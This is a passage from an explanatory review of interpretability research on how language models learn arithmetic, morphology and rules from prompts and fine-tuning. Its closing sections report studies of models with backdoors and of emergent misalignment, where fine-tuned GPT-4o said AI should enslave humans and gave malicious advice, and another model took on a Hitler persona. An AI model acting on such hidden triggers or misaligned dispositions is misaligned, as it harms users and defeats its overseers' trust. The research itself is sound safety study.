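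Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, which made it possible to check whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. The first copy that was good at arithmetic, from step 23,000 of 143,000, already relied on heuristics. Deleting 25 of the relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage from then on. The neurons still in use for heuristics at the end of training accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution at each stage. These results show no sign of a late switch like the one in grokking, though the model may have switched methods before step 23,000.

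### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They asked how the models represent numbers, and found waves like those in the modular addition network, together with a straight line. The vector for a number a is approximately a fixed matrix multiplied by nine values:

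a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With one wave, a point would trace a helix as the number a increased, moving round a circle while also moving steadily along the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark also call the version with four waves a helix. GPT-J's activations showed clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The researchers added a period of 100 because it was also prominent and because we count in tens.

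Here is 36 + 59 on the four dials:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The dials make up for each other's weaknesses. On the dial with period 100, 94 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees from 95, so a little noise could produce the wrong answer. On the dial with period 10, they are 36 degrees away. The numbers 85 and 105 match 95 exactly on the period-10 dial but are 36 degrees away on the period-100 dial. All four dials repeat after 100, so the straight line is needed to separate 95 from 195.

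To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the vector for the first number with the helix's approximation of a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. It rose by 7.21 with the helix, compared with 8.34 with the actual vector for that number, 6.13 with a standard statistical summary of the vectors that had as many dimensions as the helix, and 3.09 with a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect. Deleting the helix from the activations hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole vector.

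The helix doesn't capture everything a model represents about numbers. It did worse than the statistical summary on whole-number division, multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0.

In GPT-J, attention heads mainly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for the two numbers, a and b, to the final position. MLPs 14 to 18 then produce a helix for a + b, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this with the clock method from modular addition, but say they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices into one. They have good evidence that the model represents the total as a helix and uses it, but much less evidence of how the model computes that helix, and the pizza networks showed that different calculations can produce the same waves.

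### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the same sum, 36 + 59, through the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a separate network to imitate the model's MLPs using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then followed how the features active on this sum affected one another and the answer.

The trace shows two main paths, one that estimates the total and one that finds its last digit exactly. In the first, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for a sum near 92. In the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 plus 9" feature, which activates one for a sum ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, even though the estimate was off by 3.

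Claude seems to have memorised the addition table for single digits, as most people do, but it gets the tens from an estimate made at the same time. The method taught at school instead works from right to left and carries a 1 into the tens column.

Entries in this table are also active where no sum is written out. The "6 plus 9" feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the next period was due to start at minute 6 and last about 39 minutes, ending at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, as would be expected if the model uses the feature to calculate the last digit rather than recalling a memorised citation.

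The trace describes the imitation network, which only approximates Claude's activations, so such paths are hypotheses until an intervention on Claude, such as the citation experiment, confirms them.

Small transformers trained only on arithmetic can use more orderly methods than Claude does. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), later updated to discuss the Claude trace, contrasts their digit-by-digit methods with Claude's mixture of lookup tables and estimates. Both kinds of network can add two-digit numbers without error, so we can't tell their methods apart by looking for mistakes on such sums.

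### One mechanism or three?

The accounts overlap a good deal. The first two studies both include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so for at least those models, the heuristics and the helix must describe the same networks.

A wave can look like a heuristic when we examine a single neuron. Let s be the sum, and suppose a neuron is active only when cos(2π(s − 85)/100) is above 0.6. It responds to sums from 71 to 99, so Nikankin and colleagues would call it a range neuron. It would also respond to sums from 171 to 199 unless the straight-line part of the helix prevented it. If another neuron is active only when cos(2π(s − 5)/10) is above 0.9, it responds to all sums that end in 5 and no others. The same two kinds of information, an estimate of size and a last digit, appear in Claude. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such waves described the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons fairly well. When they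 replaced the real inputs with the fitted waves, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance that those neurons otherwise gave it.

The remaining quarter could come from heuristics that don't use waves. Neurons that respond to two equal numbers don't fit the helix, and neither do features in Claude that respond to numbers beginning with 9 or 95. The helix also affects Llama 3.1's answers less than those of the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that a model might combine the clock method with others.

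The disagreement is about how the model gets from two numbers to their sum. If it represents each number as an angle on a circle and rotates one by the other, the same components handle 6 + 9, 6 + 8 and every other pair of digits. If it looks up the last digit in a table, each pair has its own entry, and losing the entry for 6 + 9 should leave 6 + 8 intact. Rotation would be much closer to a general rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate this step, and the evidence for a table comes from a method that describes the computation with a dictionary of features, only a few of which may be active at once. This method favours tables because it tends to split a smooth rotation into separate features, one for each part of the circle. The Anthropic researchers who used it say there is no guarantee that their features are the simplest way to divide up the computation.

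Interventions could help settle whether a model adds digits by looking up sums in a table or by rotating around a dial. A researcher could damage the model's ability to add 6 and 9 by altering as few neurons as possible, then test all the other pairs of digits. The damage should stay with that pair if the model uses a table, but spread to its neighbours on the dial if the model uses rotation.

The evidence so far favours a mixture of rules and partial patterns, in which models represent numbers systematically and many neurons each use that representation to do a small, imperfect part of the calculation. GPT-J and Pythia do not follow an exact algorithm, since they correctly answered 80.5 and 77.2 per cent of sums of two numbers below 100. Llama 3.1 8B got 98 per cent right. All three did worse with larger numbers, even within that range. These models date from 2021 to 2024 and had to answer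 without written working, so their scores don't show how well current models do arithmetic. Models that read numbers one digit at a time, such as Google's Gemma 2, also need a way to combine the digits.

### Is everything a bag of heuristics?

This account of arithmetic, if correct, might extend to everything in a language model. One researcher defended that view in a 2024 forum post, partly to see how well a strong version would hold up. The post defines a heuristic as a simple, understandable function learned from the training data, such as a lookup or a logical condition. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use the results of earlier ones.

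The main objection to the hypothesis was that it can't be wrong, because any computation can be broken into simple functions if there is no limit on their number. The post concedes this and says its substantive claim is that people will be able to understand the pieces. A critic replied that this doesn't follow from the definition, since a single logic gate is easy to understand but a computer made of billions of them is not. The critic suggested adding limits that could turn out to be false, for instance that each heuristic depends on fewer than five heuristics in the layers below and can be understood without reference to more than four others in its own layer. The post's writer preferred to wait for more experiments before committing to any limits.

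Another commenter cited experiments in which GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, for example, turns "stay" into "fgnl". That shift is by far the most common on the internet, and GPT-4 was unusually good at it, as one would expect if it had learned special cases. But it was also better at small shifts than at large ones, although small shifts are mostly rarer in text. The commenter took this to mean that the model was partly carrying out the procedure, with a chance of error at each step. The post's writer replied that the model would produce the same results if it had a heuristic for moving a letter one place and could repeat it only a limited number of times.

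By this point the two were describing nearly the same mechanism, and disagreed mainly about whether to call it a heuristic. Their exchange shows why "heuristic" needs a definition that rules some mechanisms out. Nikankin and colleagues offer such a definition for arithmetic. They specify which neurons should matter for which sums, and the ablations could have proved them wrong. They also point out that while a finite list of patterns can cover every legal move in Othello, no finite list of such patterns is likely to cover every possible sum.

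### Grading models by their mechanism

If two models can get the same score by different methods, a test might grade the method as well as the answer. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) propose such grading in *Beyond Accuracy* for tasks with a known correct procedure. Their example is turning an English request into a database query. The request might ask for the "url" from the "safekeeping copy", while the database calls these "website" and "backup". The correct procedure is to look up the names in the schema, which describes the database.

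Two copies of a small language model were trained, one with the schema in every example and one without it. The second copy could learn only which names usually go with which requests. It still got 93.5 per cent of the names right on new examples, compared with 99.1 per cent for the copy that had the schema.

The researchers then made 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the schema and applied three checks to each pair:

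1. Does changing the word change which name the model prefers?
2. Does restoring the original activation at that word, in a single layer, undo at least 90 per cent of the change?
3. Does this work in the same layer as for most other pairs?

The copy trained with the schema passed all three checks on 76 per cent of the pairs, and the other copy on 59 per cent. Habibi and colleagues argue that this 17-point gap reflects a difference that ordinary accuracy does not show.

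Their own results weaken that argument. The gap in accuracy is small only when counting individual names. On whole queries, the two copies scored 94.0 and 72.1 per cent, a larger gap than in the mechanism checks. Adding or removing the schema separated the copies even more clearly. The copy that had learned to use the schema got no queries right without it, and the other copy fell from 72.1 to 10.4 per cent when given it. It is also odd that a model that never saw a schema in training passed a test for schema use more than half the time.

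The third check would be hard to apply to arithmetic. It tests whether the same layer is responsible each time, but a model with a separate heuristic for every case could pass if all the heuristics were in one layer. A mechanism test for addition would also have to specify which mechanism gets a full score, and the Claude trace describes an unorthodox method that works.

### The past tense

Psychologists and linguists had the same argument in the 1980s about how children learn past-tense verbs. English-speaking children often say "went" at first, then "goed" for a while, and later "went" again. The usual explanation was that they had discovered the rule "add -ed" and were applying it too widely.

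In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a simple neural network on 420 verbs to turn the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense. One set of connections handled both regular and irregular verbs, and nothing in the network corresponded to a stated rule. The network still formed the past tense of many new verbs correctly, and during training it went through a stage of adding -ed to irregular verbs. They concluded that behaviour can follow a rule even if the mechanism behind it contains no explicit version of that rule.

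Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) that Rumelhart and McClelland had trained the network on ten common verbs, mostly irregular, before suddenly adding 410 more, mostly regular. This change caused the childlike errors, and children experience nothing like it. The network also produced some forms that no child would, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail". Because it worked only from sounds, it couldn't give "ring" and "wring" their different past tenses, "rang" and "wrung".

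Pinker and others later defended a theory with two mechanisms. Irregular forms are stored in memory and can influence similar verbs, while regular forms come from a rule that applies to any verb, regardless of its sound or frequency. If the theory is right, a word's frequency and its similarity to other words should affect irregular forms but not regular ones.

### Available, availability

*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) examines this dispute in GPT-J, using a part of English where rules and similarity can give different answers. English often turns adjectives into nouns with -ity or -ness. Adjectives ending in -able usually take -ity, as in "availability", and those ending in -ish take -ness, as in "selfishness". Adjectives ending in -ive and -ous vary, as with "sensitivity" and "attentiveness".

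The researchers invented 50 adjectives with each of these four endings, such as "tegornable" and "friquish", and confirmed that neither the adjectives nor the nouns made from them occurred in GPT-J's training data. They used 12 prompts to test which noun GPT-J assigned the higher probability. For comparison, they fitted two existing models of human word formation to the same training data. One learns rules of varying reliability, such as "adjectives in -tive take -ity", and the other stores examples and picks a noun by similarity to them. They fitted two versions of each model, one that counted every known word once and one that gave common words more weight.

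This is how often each version agreed with GPT-J:

| Ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, weighted | Similarity, each word once | Similarity, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

All four versions make the same choice every time for the regular endings, so those endings can't distinguish them. For the variable endings, similarity weighted by frequency agrees with GPT-J best. For example, the rule for -tive turns the invented adjective "pepulative" into "pepulativity", and most adjectives in -lative do take -ity. But a very similar word, "manipulative", nearly always takes -ness in the training data, where "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times and "manipulativity" 26 times. Weighted similarity therefore favours "pepulativeness",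 and so does GPT-J.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy and not by rules, but the analogy model has only a modest advantage. For -ive, the weighted rules were not significantly worse, so only -ous gives a clear result. Even for -ous, the best version of the analogy model disagreed with GPT-J on about 30 per cent of the choices between two options. The experiment counts against one good model of rules, but a different set of rules might do better.

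They also tested the theory that GPT-J uses two mechanisms, analogy for the variable endings and a rule for the regular ones. The frequency of individual words affected GPT-J's preferences even for regular endings, which a pure rule wouldn't produce. GPT-J also seems to have stored a great deal about particular words. For nearly 49,000 adjectives from its training data, it preferred the noun that was more common there 89.5 per cent of the time. But a model could store common nouns and still have a rule for new ones, much as Claude has both a table of digits and an estimate of size. Frequency effects on familiar words are therefore weaker evidence about how GPT-J handles new words such as "friquish".

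Hofmann and colleagues report that people generalise from the number of different words that follow a pattern, while GPT-J is influenced by how often each word occurs. A single very common word can therefore make GPT-J more likely to give similar invented words an unusual form, as "manipulativeness" does. They found that this made GPT-J's predictions worse.

### How many exceptions can a rule survive?

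The linguist Charles Yang proposed an exact answer for human learners, called the Tolerance Principle. A learner who knows N words or sentences to which a rule could apply will adopt the rule only if the number of exceptions is at most

N / ln N

Yang derived the limit on exceptions by comparing the time needed to search a list of exceptions before applying a rule with the time needed to look up every case individually. For 16 sentences, the limit is 5.77 exceptions. In an experiment by Shi and Emond, 14-month-old infants learned a word-order rule from 11 sentences that followed it and 5 that broke it, but not from 10 and 6. On this theory, a learner either learns the rule or doesn't, and hearing the same sentence again makes no difference.

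Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, tested whether a transformer behaves the same way. They used BabyBERTa, a small model that learns by filling in hidden words, and trained a new copy from scratch for each condition. Each training sentence was three made-up words followed by the same three in another order. The rule swapped the first two words (A B C B A C), and exceptions swapped the last two (A B C A C B). They then gave each model pairs of sentences made from new words, one in the rule's order and one in an order absent from training (A B C C A B), and checked which sentence the model scored as more likely.

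Accuracy declined gradually as exceptions increased, with no significant drop at Yang's limit in six statistical tests. Many models did well with more exceptions than the principle allows. After four passes through the data, the models learned nothing from 4,000 sentences, even when there were no exceptions. After ten passes, they learned something from 2,000 sentences, compared with the 16 that the infants had needed.

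This counts against the Tolerance Principle as a description of BabyBERTa, but the test was lenient. For 2,000 sentences, the principle allows about 263 exceptions, or 13 per cent. A model trained with 30 per cent exceptions would still have been trained on 1,400 sentences in the rule's order and none in the alternative order used in the test. It could therefore prefer the familiar order without having learned it as a rule.

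In a second experiment, the researchers used strings of 16 binary digits that normally began with 1, and treated those beginning with 0 as exceptions. Here the models did have to choose between the two, but a model that merely copied the proportions in its training data would also prefer 1 whenever more than half of the strings began with it. The models' probabilities would be more informative than their choices. If a tenth of the training strings are exceptions, a model that tracks frequencies should give an initial 0 a probability of about 0.1, while one that has learned the rule and memorised the exceptions should give it almost no probability on new strings.

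## Do models pick up rules from prompts and fine-tuning data, and can they state them?

Language models can pick up simple rules from a few examples in a prompt, and also from fine-tuning data in which no example states the rule. They can sometimes state the rules they follow, but not always, and they don't reliably follow every rule they state. When fine-tuning data fit several rules, a model may adopt a much broader one than its trainers intended.

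A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so if a model continues "3 → 6, 5 → 10, 8 →" with 16, whatever it has picked up about doubling from the prompt must be in its activations. Researchers call this in-context learning. The algebra network with its freshly assigned letters was one example.

### Copying what came next last time

The simplest mechanism for picking up a rule from a prompt is a pair of attention heads that continues repeated sequences. Researchers call the second head an induction head. The pair works even on random tokens that never occurred together in training, so it follows a general but very literal rule that whatever followed a token before will follow it again.

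*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, in large models as well as small ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by setting the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted artificial sequences of tokens. The accuracy of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance. A model with 3 billion weights stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference.

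In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training a simplified transformer on their task moves its weights within only 19 dimensions. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head. The time it took to appear grew with the square of the context length.

### A vector that stands for a task

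Copying can't explain how a model continues a list of opposites with a pair that isn't in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that a few attention heads in GPT-J carry information about which task the examples show. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) describes how to extract it:

1. Run the model on many prompts with examples of the task, and average the output of each head.
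2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show the task. Run the model again with one head's output set to its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Do this for every head, choose the few heads with the largest effects and add up their averages:

   v = ā₁ + ā₂ + ā₃ + …

The sum v is the function vector. To test whether it causes the model to perform the task, researchers add it to the residual stream on an unrelated prompt. If the vector is for opposites, the model should continue a prompt that ends in "fast" with "slow", even though the prompt contains no examples of opposites. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) says that adding the vector causes the model to perform the task.

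This is good evidence that the heads encode which task to perform in a form that works in other contexts. It is weaker evidence that the model learned a rule from the prompt, because GPT-J's training data contained many pairs of opposites, and the vector may only select an ability the model already had.

### Heads that track roles instead of words

A rule about arbitrary words avoids this problem. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B two examples of a pattern and the start of a third. In the pattern ABA the third item repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. After "dog cup dog" and "pen sky pen", "map fig" should continue with "map". The tokens were random, so associations between words could not help. The model was right 95 per cent of the time.

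Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of heads do the work in turn:

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third item of each example with the earlier two and mark it as an A or a B.
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt look back at those marks and predict that the next item will be an A, or a B.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that has this role in the unfinished example and copy it.

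Their main causal test uses pairs of prompts with the same answer but different rules. Shortened to one example each, a pair might be "dog cup dog, map fig" and "cup dog dog, fig map". The answer to both is "map", which is the first item in one prompt and the second in the other. The test copies a head's output from the second prompt into the first. The answer should stay the same if the head carries the word "map", but change to "fig", the second item of the first prompt, if it carries the role B. For the heads in the first two groups, the model's scores moved towards "fig".

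Yang and colleagues then removed heads one after another, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero for all three groups. When they removed the least important heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove nearly all of them to get the same drop.

Symbolic induction heads are largely distinct from ordinary induction heads. Across all heads, scores for symbolic induction and ordinary induction correlated at only 0.13. Symbolic induction scores correlated at 0.82 with function vector scores, so the heads that predict a role seem to be mostly the same ones that carry a function vector.

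The roles aren't perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups kept some information about the particular words. The model also had to distinguish only two rules, so its success doesn't show that the same heads could handle a pattern with five roles, or one in which a rule has exceptions.

### Varied data and the rule variable

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on the same two patterns to find out when symbolic mechanisms appear. They averaged the activations at the third item separately over many ABA prompts and many ABB prompts, then added the difference between the two averages to the activations on new prompts. When a model first reached 95 per cent accuracy, they measured the flip rate, which is the share of prompts on which this addition made the model give the other rule's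 answer.

| Distinct tokens in training | Rules | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

With few tokens and few rules, the models first solved the task by a method that worked on new prompts but didn't depend on a separate variable for the rule. After much longer training, their flip rates rose sharply, as in grokking.

In another experiment, Li and Webb let each token appear in only one role during training, so the third item alone revealed the rule. The models still answered new prompts of this kind almost perfectly, but their flip rate was close to zero. When Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but those with larger vocabularies succeeded. They kept the number of training prompts at two million when they varied the vocabulary, so greater variety didn't also mean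 more data, unlike in the Othello and taxi experiments.

The design of the transformer mattered less. A plain MLP with no attention reached a flip rate of 100 per cent, though it needed about twice as many training steps. Li and Webb conclude that diverse data, not architecture, causes symbolic mechanisms to emerge. Of the three kinds of head that Yang and colleagues found in Llama, the small transformers developed only symbol abstraction heads. Instead of using the other two, they kept the two query words in separate subspaces and rotated those subspaces under one rule but not the other, which put the right word where the output matrix would read it. How the MLP applies the rule is unknown.

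In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) found another method in a small transformer that applies functions defined in its prompt. A prompt might state that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and that applying the function S in "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". S therefore outputs the colour of its second argument, then the first, then the second again, so "A S B" should give "blue red blue". The transformer got 94 per cent of 2,000 new problems right.

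The network applies S without a vector that stands for it. Attention heads first label each colour in the example with the position of the letter it came from, so "pink blue pink" becomes third, first, third. (S itself is in second position.) Other heads label the new letters in the same way, with A as first and B as third. The last heads then output the colours in the order third, first, third. Tang and colleagues could steer the output predictably by editing these activations. The same procedure works for every function of this kind, so it is a more general rule than any single function the network applies.

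### Finding a hidden rule and acting on it

Large models face harder problems in real use, where they have to find a rule among irrelevant details and then apply it over several steps. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built HERO'S JOURNEY, a set of text games, to test this. In one game, the player must buy the right weapon before facing a guardian. The guardian's class determines the weapon's size and the guardian's role determines its colour, so a ranger who is also a berserker might require a colossal grey weapon. The model isn't told this rule, but it reads accounts of earlier journeys that contain enough information to work it out, mixed with accounts that follow no pattern. In four of the eight tasks the hidden rule concerns an object, and in the other four it concerns an extra step, such as performing a ritual before or after the purchase.

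A model could also win by trying every weapon, so the score multiplies its success rate by its efficiency:

efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of attempts needed to try everything, and t is the number the model took. If n is 9, success at the first attempt scores 1, at the third 0.25 and at the ninth 0. Separately, the researchers asked each model to describe the rule and had another language model grade the description from 0 to 2.

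Across six models and eight tasks, the correlation between acting on the rule and stating it was 0.54, compared with 0.85 in people. The human figure comes from only seven participants, and both figures partly reflect some tasks being easier overall. Still, people who missed the rule generally couldn't complete the task efficiently, whereas some models did fairly well even though they could barely describe the rule. The correlation among models was weaker, at 0.36, for rules about extra steps. On average, people beat the strongest model by 13 per cent at acting on the rule and 30 per cent at stating it.

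Zheng and colleagues also varied how much evidence the models saw. On several tasks, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B improved until they had just enough accounts to determine the rule, and doubling the number of accounts didn't help further. This is what we'd expect if the models were inferring the rule. On another task, they did best with too little evidence to determine the rule and got worse as they saw more. Copying a weapon from the accounts often works when the accounts mention only a few. The models' scores on this task rose and fell with how often copying worked, so the same model can infer the rule in one game and copy in another.

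### Testing a guess

In those games the evidence is complete from the start. A scientist has to decide what evidence to collect, and people are often bad at it. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and let them test other triples. Many guessed "even numbers increasing by two" and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12. These fitted, but the actual rule allowed any increasing sequence.

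*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with categories of things. The model has up to 20 turns and wins by stating the rule. A game might start with three vertebrates when the rule is "animals". If the model suspects "vertebrates", proposing three more vertebrates cannot reveal the mistake. It has to try something its guess excludes, such as three insects.

Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won the most, at 75 per cent, while the smallest reasoning model, GPT-5-Nano, won 12 per cent. The best model not trained for extended reasoning won 41 per cent. The more often a model proposed examples it expected to fit, the less often it tended to win (correlation −0.78). GPT-5.2-Chat did this in 27 per cent of its tests, and the models not trained for extended reasoning did so in 66 to 82 per cent. The pattern also held across individual games in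 a statistical model that accounted for differences between the language models. Failure at this task therefore depends a good deal on how a model gathers evidence, and a model that scores low may still be able to represent the rule.

GPT-5.2-Chat and GPT-5.4-mini are also no longer among the strongest models, so neither benchmark is a good guide to what the best ones can now do.

### Following a rule given in words

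*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from a phrase critics coined in 2021 for systems that string words together without regard to meaning. It tests models on invented languages, which the prompt describes in words, without sample output. Following these instructions requires word combinations that hardly ever occur, so models that only repeated familiar combinations should fail. Because the prompt states the rules, the experiment tests whether models can follow rules, not whether they can discover them.

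In one task, two versions of a prompt listed the same letter pairs, all rare in English. One version asked the model to write a story in a language made of these pairs, and the other asked for an ordinary English story. In GPT-4o's typical story, the rare pairs made up 57 per cent of all letter pairs in the first case and 0.2 per cent in the second, so seeing the pairs in the prompt can't by itself explain why the model used them. Three of the other four models also showed a clear difference. The exception was Llama, the only model without instruction training.

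The two translation tasks were much harder. One required about 15 changes at once, including to vocabulary, tenses and word order, and every model came closer to the right answer than random strings did. The other required about 17 changes and used mainly digits and punctuation, so the answer shared no characters with the prompt. On this second task, Qwen with written reasoning scored 0.65 for similarity to the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and two models scored 0.

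Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can act on the meaning of an instruction when surface statistics favour something else. Their results are evidence against the extreme view they set out to test, that models have only superficial patterns of symbols, but don't rule out a milder view, that models depend heavily on familiar forms. The collapse on the last task supports the milder view, and the researchers say that familiar forms still constrain what the models produce.

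### Do people reason any differently?

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) argue in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* that people are sensitive to the same irrelevant details as language models. Critics often treat this sensitivity as a sign that a model is matching patterns and not reasoning. The researchers gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the coffee gets either warmer or colder. Seventy-nine per cent of people correctly chose "colder". With "stew" in place of "coffee", fewer than 1 per cent did.

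People averaged 71 per cent across all scenarios in the main experiment. Google's Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers best matched theirs, averaged 61 per cent and tended to score lower on the same kinds of scenario as people did, with a correlation of 0.89 across categories. People who saw the same question twice tended to repeat their mistake, so their errors weren't random.

Studdiford and Lupyan looked for the cause inside the models by patching attention heads one at a time. Some heads changed the answer most when the patch came from a prompt with a different object, such as a mountain in place of a painting. Others responded more to changes that should matter, such as south in place of north. When they removed heads of the first kind, the match between Gemma's answers and people's fell quickly. Removing heads of the second kind reduced the match less than removing random heads did.

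The researchers conclude that pattern matching makes the models' answers human-like, and that people probably reason in much the same way. The behavioural evidence is strong. The inference to a shared mechanism is weaker, because only the models were patched, and different mechanisms can produce the same mistakes. The ablation result is also close to what one would expect from the way the heads were chosen. If people's answers vary with the object in the scenario, removing the heads that respond to objects should make a model's answers less like theirs. Some of the "mistakes" may also be sensible readings of a badly told story, since someone who hears that Ali turned on the stove may assume that the stew is there to be heated.

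This needn't conflict with the finding that some heads in Llama track roles. Yang and colleagues used random words, so the model had only the pattern to go on, whereas the objects in everyday scenarios are usually informative. Studdiford and Lupyan did find heads that respond to the structure of a scenario. The strongest models they tested, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90 and 87 per cent, above the human average, and resembled people less. It is unknown whether those models rely more on abstract structure or just have better patterns.

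### Rules scattered across training examples

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. A fine-tuned model can't look back at the examples when it answers, so it has to combine what it learned from them during training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear demonstration that models can state a rule learned this way. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without examples in the prompt or written reasoning.

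Other models trained only on the results of individual coin flips and could state whether the coin was biased. Others trained on input-output pairs from an unknown function and could write out its definition or compute its inverse. Treutlein and colleagues call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. They found it unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated structures.

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to a model's own habits in *Tell Me About Yourself*. They fine-tuned models to choose risky options in economic decisions, or to write computer code with security flaws. The models could describe these habits even though the training data never did. For example, a model trained to write flawed code described its code as insecure. Some models could also identify whether they had a backdoor, a habit that appears only when the prompt contains a particular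 trigger, though by default they couldn't state the trigger.

A fine-tuned model may describe its own behaviour accurately without having examined it. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that in many of these experiments fine-tuning had roughly the effect of adding one constant vector to the activations, which pushes the model towards a general concept. If that concept were "risky", the same vector would make the model choose gambles and make it more likely to call itself a risk-taker.

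### When the data fit more than one rule

Fine-tuning that pushes a model towards a general concept can change its behaviour more broadly than the trainers want. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these eight questions. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, 6 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned.

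The examples fit the rule "write insecure code", but they also fit "harm the user when you can". A control experiment helps to separate the two by keeping the flawed code but having the user request insecure code for a computer security class. The misalignment disappeared, so the model had apparently responded to what the original examples implied about the assistant's intentions, and not just to the code. Most of the misaligned model's answers were still ordinary, however, so even the broader rule describes its behaviour only some of the time.

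In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues found the same kind of overreach with data that look harmless:

| Fine-tuning data | A narrow rule that fits | What the model did elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated names for species of birds | Use old names for birds | Answered as if it were the nineteenth century, for example citing the telegraph as a recent invention |
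| 90 facts that match Hitler's biography but are harmless one by one | Give these answers to these questions | Took on the persona of Hitler |

In both cases, the broad rule explains all the examples. A person shown a long list of bird names from an old book might also guess that the speaker was from another century, but wouldn't usually take the list as an instruction to speak that way about everything.

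In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why models learn the broad rule instead of the narrow one. They showed that a model can learn only the narrow rule if training also penalises it for changing its answers on other subjects. Compared with this narrow solution, the general one achieved a lower loss, was more robust to random disturbances, and had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary text of the kind used in pre-training. These differences help explain why ordinary fine-tuning finds the general solution first. Training also favoured the more efficient solution in modular addition, but there it was the one the researchers wanted.

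### Following without stating, and stating without following

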